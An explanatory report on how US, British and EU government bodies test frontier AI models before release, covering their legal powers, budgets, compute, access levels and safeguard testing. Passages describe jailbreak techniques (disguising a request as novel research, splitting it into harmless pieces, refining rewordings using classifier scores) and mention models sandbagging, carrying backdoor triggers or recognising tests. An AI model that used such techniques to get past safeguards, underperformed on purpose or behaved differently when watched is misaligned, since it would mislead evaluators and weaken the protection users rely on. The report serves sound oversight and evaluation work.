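# How governments test frontier AI models before release, and how their reviewers record what they find

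## Which government bodies test frontier models, and what can they decide?

Governments test frontier models, which are very capable AI systems, usually before their developers release them, to find out whether the models could help someone break into computer networks, make a biological or chemical weapon, or do other serious harm. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The European Commission's AI Office has a different job because it enforces a law.

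A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most capable models in use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was one when it appeared in June 2026. The Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the frontier moves. A model can therefore leave the category within months without changing. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing such a model before its release, with the testing done by someone other than its user. An evaluator might give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how many steps of a break-in it completes without human help.

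Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the model through training, so that it refuses, for example, to explain how to make a nerve agent. They place others around the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier might cut off a reply partway through when it starts to describe how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past safeguards. For example, a user might present a forbidden question as research for a novel, or break it into pieces that each look harmless. Evaluators call a jailbreak universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests.

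Evaluators assess a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. They learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who had found a jailbreak, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with weakened or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### Measuring, judging and deciding

Testing involves three separate jobs. The first is measurement, which might show that a model finished eight of the ten steps in a simulated attack. The second is judging whether that result is tolerable, given the safeguards and what attackers can already do with other tools. The third is deciding whether the developer may sell the model, must hold it back, or may offer it only to selected customers.

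In other industries, one public agency can do most of this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, makes the comparison with American car safety, where government staff crash the cars, publish the data and set the national standards. No American agency does all three jobs for AI models. CAISI tests models, but nobody has published a standard for an acceptable result. The release decision formally belongs to the developer, although the events of June 2026 put that in some doubt.

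### CAISI, a tester by invitation

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with other countries. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Most of its agreements and published assessments use the name CAISI.

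NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the office's official duties. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models and coordinate tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. CAISI is also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it both an evaluator of American models and one of their advocates abroad.

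CAISI cannot require developers to supply models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made early agreements with NIST that covered major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of models that were still unreleased.

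Congress does not seem to have established CAISI in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators dated July 9, lists only a bill that would make pre-deployment evaluation mandatory for certain models and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later mentioned two more early attempts, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Associated Press's November account of CAISI describes no new statute either. CAISI very probably still depends on the commerce secretary's decisions, which a later secretary could reverse.

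CAISI's leadership is unsettled too. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

It is less clear who directs CAISI's staff day to day. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally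 to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings. Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence, and perhaps more money.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government computer systems. The part about frontier models is Section 3, which is short.

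The order's opening lines assign the work to the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), who had 60 days to carry it out. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order gave that secretary no other part in the work. The order does not mention CAISI by name, so CAISI's staff, the government's most experienced testers of frontier models, had no guaranteed role in the new scheme, though they may have had a role in practice since.

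Paragraph (a) requires these officials to develop a classified benchmarking process (a set of secret tests) for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others. It is unclear whether "such a determination" refers only to the threshold or also to the decision on each model. Paragraph (b) doesn't settle this, because it names only "the Federal Government" as deciding whether a particular model qualifies.

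The threshold depends on hacking ability alone. A model that could coach a beginner through producing a pathogen, but was mediocre at cyberattacks, would not meet it. Many frontier models may therefore not count as "covered frontier models". Crossing the threshold only brings a model into the review process, and Section 3 of the order does not set a level of ability at which release becomes unacceptable.

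Paragraph (b) calls for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property. They could also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

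In the order's text, the 30 days run up to the planned release to *other trusted partners*, although news reports often describe them as running up to the public release, which comes later. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows the whole sequence could wait well over 30 days before releasing it to ordinary customers.

Under paragraph (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Section 5 adds a standard provision that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose review ran past the 30 days could not sue on the basis of the order.

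The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to reveal the risks.

A White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The administration did not publish the text, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what the public knows about the document comes from a lawsuit over its release. The government listed but withheld a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

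The framework is only seven pages long and leaves much unsettled. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to the British testers, who depend on American companies for many of the models they examine.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

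The government held up a release before the framework was finished. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. A source described the request to Axios, whose article *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Both offices are part of the White House, and neither is a testing body.

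OpenAI complied, writing in its June 26 announcement, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Around 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved the release, and the model became public the next day, after a delay of about two weeks. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first American frontier model to clear a government access process.

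The Center for American Progress argues that this is licensing in all but name. On June 12, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use. The think tank argues that when officials approached OpenAI about two weeks later, the company knew what could happen to a developer that displeased them, so their request was not really voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy group with quite different politics, likewise describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

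The plain words of paragraph (c) and OpenAI's own account support the other view. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "licence". In the legal sense, a licence exists where releasing a model without permission is unlawful, and Executive Order 14409 creates no such requirement. In the practical sense, a licence exists where a developer expects the consequences of releasing without approval to be so serious that it will wait. OpenAI's conduct in June fits the practical sense. Its president announced the company's choice as bad news, which suggests that he was not free to make a different one.

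Even so, the evidence for a licensing *system* is weaker than the term implies. Both events happened before the framework existed, so they show how officials behaved in June, not what the seven-page framework requires. Export controls are also a separate legal power, which the government would have had without the order. The case for the licensing view would be stronger if a second or third model were held back until officials approved it, and much weaker if a developer turned down a request, released its model and suffered no consequences.

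Legal commentators also disagree about what would be better. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order creates the framework for a workable regime but doesn't make it mandatory. A statute could address both complaints by making testing compulsory and giving developers published criteria and a way to appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress asks Congress for something close to that.

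### The United Kingdom: testing without legal powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fine one that refuses, or forbid a release.

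These institutes have technical skill that developers find useful and agreements that give them access. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In such work, UK AISI measures the model and tells the developer what it found. Its staff may well judge how serious the results are, and they can share that judgment with ministers. But the institute does not certify models as safe, and the developer decides what to do next.

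Under this arrangement, a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. But its engineers may talk more openly about an unfinished model with testers who have no power to punish them for its faults.

### The European Union: powers that arrive with the market

Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this task to its AI Office. Developers' duties under these rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

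Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must do the initial evaluation, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the high-impact capabilities that create such risk.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request documents and information. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Commission must adopt implementing rules that set out the detailed arrangements for these evaluations.

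Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce that risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request, or refuses access for an evaluation, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

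These powers are much stronger than anything CAISI or UK AISI has, but they mainly apply once a model goes on sale in the EU, by which time American or British testers may have had it for weeks. No article requires the developer of a general-purpose model to obtain approval before release, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission also has no authority over releases elsewhere.

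The table lists the formal powers. It includes the Commerce Department's export controls because officials used them in June 2026 to take models off the market, although these controls are not a testing power.

| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department decisions and voluntary agreements; apparently no statute of its own | None | None |
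| NSA (US) | Executive Order 14409, for the threshold of cyber ability | None under the order | None under the order |
| Commerce Department (US) | Export-control law | Not a testing power | Forced two Anthropic models out of public use |
| UK AISI | Part of a government department; no regulatory statute | None | None |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act, Articles 88 to 94 and 101 | Yes, backed by fines | No prior approval; can require restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |

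## What staff, money and computing power does the work take?

An agency that has gained access to a model through legal powers or an agreement still needs specialists who can write and mark tests, and enough money to run the model through them many times. CAISI had about $15 million for all its work in 2026, while UK AISI has £66 million a year. Money matters more than it did a few years ago, because the newest models keep solving harder tasks the longer testers pay to run them.

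### The people behind one evaluation

When an agency tests whether a model can break into a company's network, cyber specialists build a practice network and estimate how long a skilled human would need to get through it. Afterwards they read the records of the model's attempts, since it may reach its target through a fault that no real company's network would have.

Machine-learning engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it type commands, read the results and try again. They also do much of the elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a long task only because it has lost track of its earlier steps, so the engineers might add a tool that condenses its history. Statisticians work out how many attempts each task needs and how much chance could have affected the score.

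Biology and chemistry tests need experts to mark them. Someone with laboratory experience would notice if instructions for growing a pathogen omitted the step that usually goes wrong, while an engineer could think they were complete. UK AISI has a chem-bio team, which published a study in October 2026 on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. The institute also has a red team, which attacks safeguards and looks for models that act against their users' intentions.

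Security staff protect the unreleased model and the secret tests from theft, and they stop AI agents from reaching real computers while practising attacks. Someone must then explain the results to officials who may know little about AI. UK AISI has direct access to the top of government because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

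NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for 34 new posts for CAISI, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluations scientists, four research engineers or scientists and two senior cyber offence specialists. The others include two data scientists, two physical scientists and three administrative or technical support staff. No job title mentions biology, although NIST gave chemical and biological threats as a reason for the expansion. Biologists could fill some of the general research posts, or CAISI could borrow them from other agencies.

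Some of the posts need security clearances, though the list doesn't show which. American officials generally need a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see classified material. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's cyber tests classified, so the specialists who write them, the engineers who run them, the statisticians who analyse the scores and anyone who briefs officials on the results would all need clearances. A biologist would need one to compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, but not to mark a test built from published papers. Clearances can take months and are generally open only to citizens, which rules out many AI researchers working in the United States.

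### Budgets and pay

CAISI's $15 million comes from two sources, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million in its annual spending law. The other $5 million is temporary, because it is half of a loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems.

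The $10 million for CAISI was a maximum. The spending agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, set aside "up to" that amount for CAISI and "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams; in May 2024 it had just over 30 technical researchers. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities and can award more than £15 million in research grants. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would mean CAISI has a few dozen people.

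The European Commission's AI Office is harder to compare because it oversees parts of the AI Act unrelated to testing frontier models. Its total headcount is therefore a poor measure of its testing capacity.

In its 2027 budget request, NIST asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding by $16 million, from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the planned total as $28 million. The increase for CAISI was the only programme increase in a budget that would cut most of NIST's other research. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations. NIST said it would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

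Staff pay and benefits would take up about $5.1 million of the increase in the first year, or roughly a third. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, equipment, communications and utilities. The breakdown has no separate line for computing power, so it is hard to tell how many long test runs the increase would buy.

Most of the new scientific and technical posts would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. NIST expected the posts to take time to fill and budgeted for only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

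Congress had not settled the 2027 budget six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) was still a draft for committee use on November 12.

Other proposals would change how much Congress may give CAISI in later years. In late June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in law and authorise its funding, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also drafted a much broader bill, the Great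 American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million. They had not introduced it when Transformer described it in the summer.

An authorisation only permits spending. Congress must still appropriate the money, so CAISI could have a $100 million authorisation and receive $10 million.

| Funding | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | In force for fiscal 2026 |
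| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million over two years | Loan |
| NIST's 2027 request | $27 million | Congress still undecided in mid-November 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Advanced by a House committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, the administration fired the director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer linked the firing partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Bennet described Chris Fall's departure in July as a resignation, but Representative Ro Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men. Khanna asked the commerce secretary for the reasons in a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on August 13.

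Arvind Raman, the acting head, also had to run NIST, an agency with more than 2,700 posts. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only about two weeks before Fall left. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, so both jobs were new to him.

The turnover doesn't seem to have stopped the testing. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was continuing its evaluations and research as before. Its senior technical staff included Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. A small team can keep running tests without a permanent director as long as its engineers and specialists stay.

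The greater harm is probably to relationships outside the team. A director negotiates access with developers and defends unwelcome results to officials. Fall, for example, held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration during the dispute over the company's models. Each new director has to rebuild those relationships, and an acting director may not stay long enough to do it. If three senior officials move to the White House, as planned in October, a team of a few dozen will also lose much of its experience.

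CAISI may also find it harder to recruit. It needs people who have worked on frontier models, and most of them have worked for a handful of companies. Burns's removal suggests that someone can lose a government job because of this experience.

### Why small computing budgets understate cyber ability

UK AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* gives evidence that many tests stop too early. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. A token is a small piece of text, often shorter than a word, and an agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or writes a command. If the agent reaches the limit before finishing, the evaluators record a failure.

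UK AISI's researchers gave models computing budgets from small to very large and recorded how their success changed. They also looked at how reliably each model succeeded, how many tokens it needed and the hardest task it could complete. The underlying paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports tests of up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and medicine. One of the briefing's cyber analyses covered 78 tasks and 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

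The main cyber comparison was between budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The researchers expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. With the larger budget, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model. Models solved around 8% of the cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens.

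According to the briefing, a low token limit affects the longest tasks most because agents need more tokens to complete them. In cyber and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. One simulated attack, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that UK AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

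Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the estimated growth in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An agency that always tested at the lower limit could underestimate how capable the latest model is and how capable the next one is likely to be.

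These results come mainly from narrow cyber exercises with clear signs of success. More tokens help less when an agent can't easily check its own work. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The 14-hour figure is an estimate from a fitted curve, and human working time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

The cyber finding matters for a release decision because attackers can afford the larger budgets. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A government that stops its own test after a few dollars' worth of tokens therefore can't sensibly rule out an attack.

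### What a larger test costs

The cost of a set of runs is tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token. For example, 80 cyber tasks with ten attempts at each make 800 runs. If the most expensive run in the March study used its full 50 million tokens, the price was at most $1.20 per million tokens.

With a limit of 5 million tokens:

80 × 10 × 5 million × $1.20 per million = $4,800

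With ten times that limit:

80 × 10 × 50 million × $1.20 per million = $48,000

The total would be $48,000 if all 800 runs used their full allowance. Many runs end sooner, and at the study's average of $10 each, all 800 would cost $8,000. Even $48,000 is about a third of one scientist's salary in NIST's request.

The total grows quickly when an agency tests more than one version of a model. It might test an early version and the one the developer plans to release, each with and without safeguards. Testing those four versions on three sets of tasks of this size would cost up to $576,000 for a single model, or nearly 4% of CAISI's 2026 funding. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At 500 million per attempt, the same work would cost up to $5.8 million.

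These illustrative costs use prices for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may cost more or less per token. They also leave out the cost of staff time and of running the practice networks, which must stay up longer when agents work longer.

More tokens eventually stop being worth the money. Irregular, the security company that worked with UK AISI on the March study, suggests tracking the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high because few short runs succeed, falls as runs get longer, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Cost per success is a good guide to an efficient budget, but an agency looking for the worst a model can do may need to spend more.

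### Stopping early

UK AISI has released a free tool called optstop that can cut the number of repeat attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. Evaluators normally choose the number of attempts in advance and run them all, even when a model has passed the same task nine times in a row. Optstop updates its estimate of the model's performance as results arrive. It ends the runs for a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or new results no longer change the range of likely values.

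In a test with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the runs across nine conditions, which covered three types of scoring and three levels of model performance. The overall conclusions matched those from the full set of runs. A 57% saving would reduce the bill in the $48,000 example to about $21,000.

A cyber evaluation may save less than this. The tests in UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of questions rather than long simulated attacks. A plan with only two or three attempts per task also leaves fewer attempts to cut. And optstop reduces the number of runs but doesn't make each one cheaper.

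Rare successes pose a more serious problem. Cutting runs by 97% leaves fewer than one run for every three items, so most items are never run. That may be fine for estimating an average score, but a tester looking for one dangerous ability can't assume that the skipped tasks were harmless. Optstop reduces this risk by collecting more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Evaluators can also run the full test and have Optstop record where it would have stopped. For the most dangerous tasks, they should probably do that until they have evidence from similar tests.

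### Ways to add capacity

The simplest way to add capacity is for Congress or Parliament to give the agency more money. The agency can then hire its own specialists and pay for its own test runs without owing anything to a developer, but it becomes more dependent on the politicians who control its budget. NIST's request described the funding increase for CAISI partly as a way to promote American AI and US dominance over foreign competitors. A reviewer working under that goal may find it awkward to report a serious fault in an American model.

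The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, has proposed using federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor, to assess frontier models. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint some of them, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to do this under Executive Order 14409. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

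Liu worries mainly that the NSA both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The research centres that would act as an additional assessor already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take more time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

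The proposal would do more to make reviews independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the organisations that check the NSA's work. A centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to contradict the NSA. Publishing the assessors' methods or letting another department appoint the assessors would help. The outside assessment could also take up part of the review period, which is at most 30 days, unless the assessors worked alongside the government's testers.

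The Energy Department's national laboratories have nuclear-weapons experts and some of the country's largest supercomputers. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to that department, among other departments. But the department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which could give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Developers could supply engineers and free computing power. Their engineers know the model best and can quickly fix tests that fail for technical reasons. But a company that pays for the test runs can also limit them, and a low limit makes its model look safer. Company engineers might also learn what the secret tests contain. An agency can reduce these risks by fixing the budget before testing starts and letting only its own staff mark the results.

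Developers usually keep their most capable models on servers they control, so UK AISI can't simply move one to a British supercomputer. Public computing is more useful for models that anyone can download and for the institute's own research.

CAISI and UK AISI can also divide the work, as they did in July 2026 when they jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They then don't have to build the same test twice, but a fault in a shared test would mislead both governments.

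### How large should the team be?

A small team of experts can do a lot. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with far less money than its British counterpart. Senior people in a small office can read the evidence themselves instead of relying on summaries, and fewer people need access to an unreleased model. Tools such as optstop help them do more with their budgets. Making the office bigger wouldn't solve CAISI's biggest political problem. Transformer argues that CAISI had little influence over the government's decisions in June, and that more money alone would not give it the authority to do its job.

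One reason to have a large team is that the tests require a range of skills. An expert in network attacks can't mark a virology test, and a second virologist has to check the first one's work. Developers may also release several models in the same month, while a long cyber test takes up staff and computers for days. In a team with only two cyber specialists, one resignation could delay every cyber evaluation.

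Transformer offers some evidence that scale helps. It found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable described several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. But developers choose what goes into those documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings in classified settings. UK AISI may also have had more time or better access.

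CAISI probably needs a larger team than it has now, though not necessarily one as large as UK AISI's. It should have at least two specialists in each field, so that one can check the other's judgement, and a computing budget that grows with the length of the tests. The 34 extra posts NIST has requested would partly meet the need for specialists. Whether $27 million would cover the computing depends on how many models CAISI has to test and how long each run needs to be.

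## What must a developer hand over, and for how long?

Even a government office with enough specialists and computing power can test only what the developer lets it use. One developer might offer a week with the finished product, while another might also provide a version without safeguards and its own test results, and allow a month to examine everything.

### Six levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three broad types. Black-box access means sending requests and reading the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings and some ability to change them, and white-box access opens those workings completely. A finer scale of six levels makes it easier to see what each added form of access is useful for.

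The lowest level of access is ordinary queries to the model that customers will get. Evaluators can use them to test whether the product refuses harmful requests. Without this access before release, they would discover a dangerous gap in those refusals no sooner than anyone else.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows what it could do for someone who had got past them. For example, SecureBio, a private biosecurity organisation, tested whether OpenAI's model could help someone evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so testing them could not show what the model was able to do. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%.

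The next level is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. It can show whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it decided not to, which is often unclear from the final answer. Evaluators have to read this reasoning with some caution, since it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. An evaluator who can see these numbers can work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose a harmful answer is three tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 in turn:

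0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The model would give this answer about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the text would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation is most useful for short, fixed answers, because a model could word a long attack plan in many ways, each unlikely.

Evaluators who are allowed to train the model further can look for abilities that no prompt brings out. The model may have learned to avoid a subject, or it may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A little training on similar tasks can sometimes recover the ability. This level of access also matters when the developer plans to let customers train the model, because some may train it not to refuse requests.

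The highest level of access is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Evaluators could then search for a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger such as an odd phrase nobody would think to type. They could also look for internal signs that the model recognises a test, even when its answers and reasoning don't show it.

Evaluators don't need their own copy of the weights for most of this work. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let evaluators inspect the model's internal activity through a controlled interface. A separate copy would be most useful for classified tests, since the government could run them without sending secret questions through a company's computers.

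### What has to come with the model

Evaluators also need to know what the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer, although the company applied stricter rules to some of this work in Fable 5. An evaluator who relied on the older rules might report intended behavior as a jailbreak.

More detailed documentation helps evaluators attack the safeguards efficiently. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards fit together, known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers gave to particular requests. Evaluators can use those scores to see which rewordings come close to getting through and then refine them, whereas much of the job is guesswork if they see only a refusal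 message.

The developer's own test results are useful too, especially when time is short. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR ran only a few tests itself. This let it consider far more evidence than its own testing would have provided, but it had to trust numbers it hadn't produced.

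A government evaluator can reduce that dependence by repeating a sample of the developer's tests. If the scores match, the developer's other results deserve more confidence. If they don't, the evaluator needs the full transcripts to find out why, and developers are especially reluctant to share those.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. They may train it further, adjust a classifier or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). Any of these changes can make a test result out of date.

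SecureBio first received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers switched off but the model's trained refusals still in place. That version refused 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier OpenAI models in the same state had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated version that used the same underlying model and refused 100% of the requests.

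A report on the early version alone would have described a weakness that the update removed. It would be more dangerous if a developer weakened its safeguards after a good result, because officials might still rely on that result. In this case, ordinary users had another layer of protection, since every version with production safeguards refused the requests throughout. The trained refusals mattered in case someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

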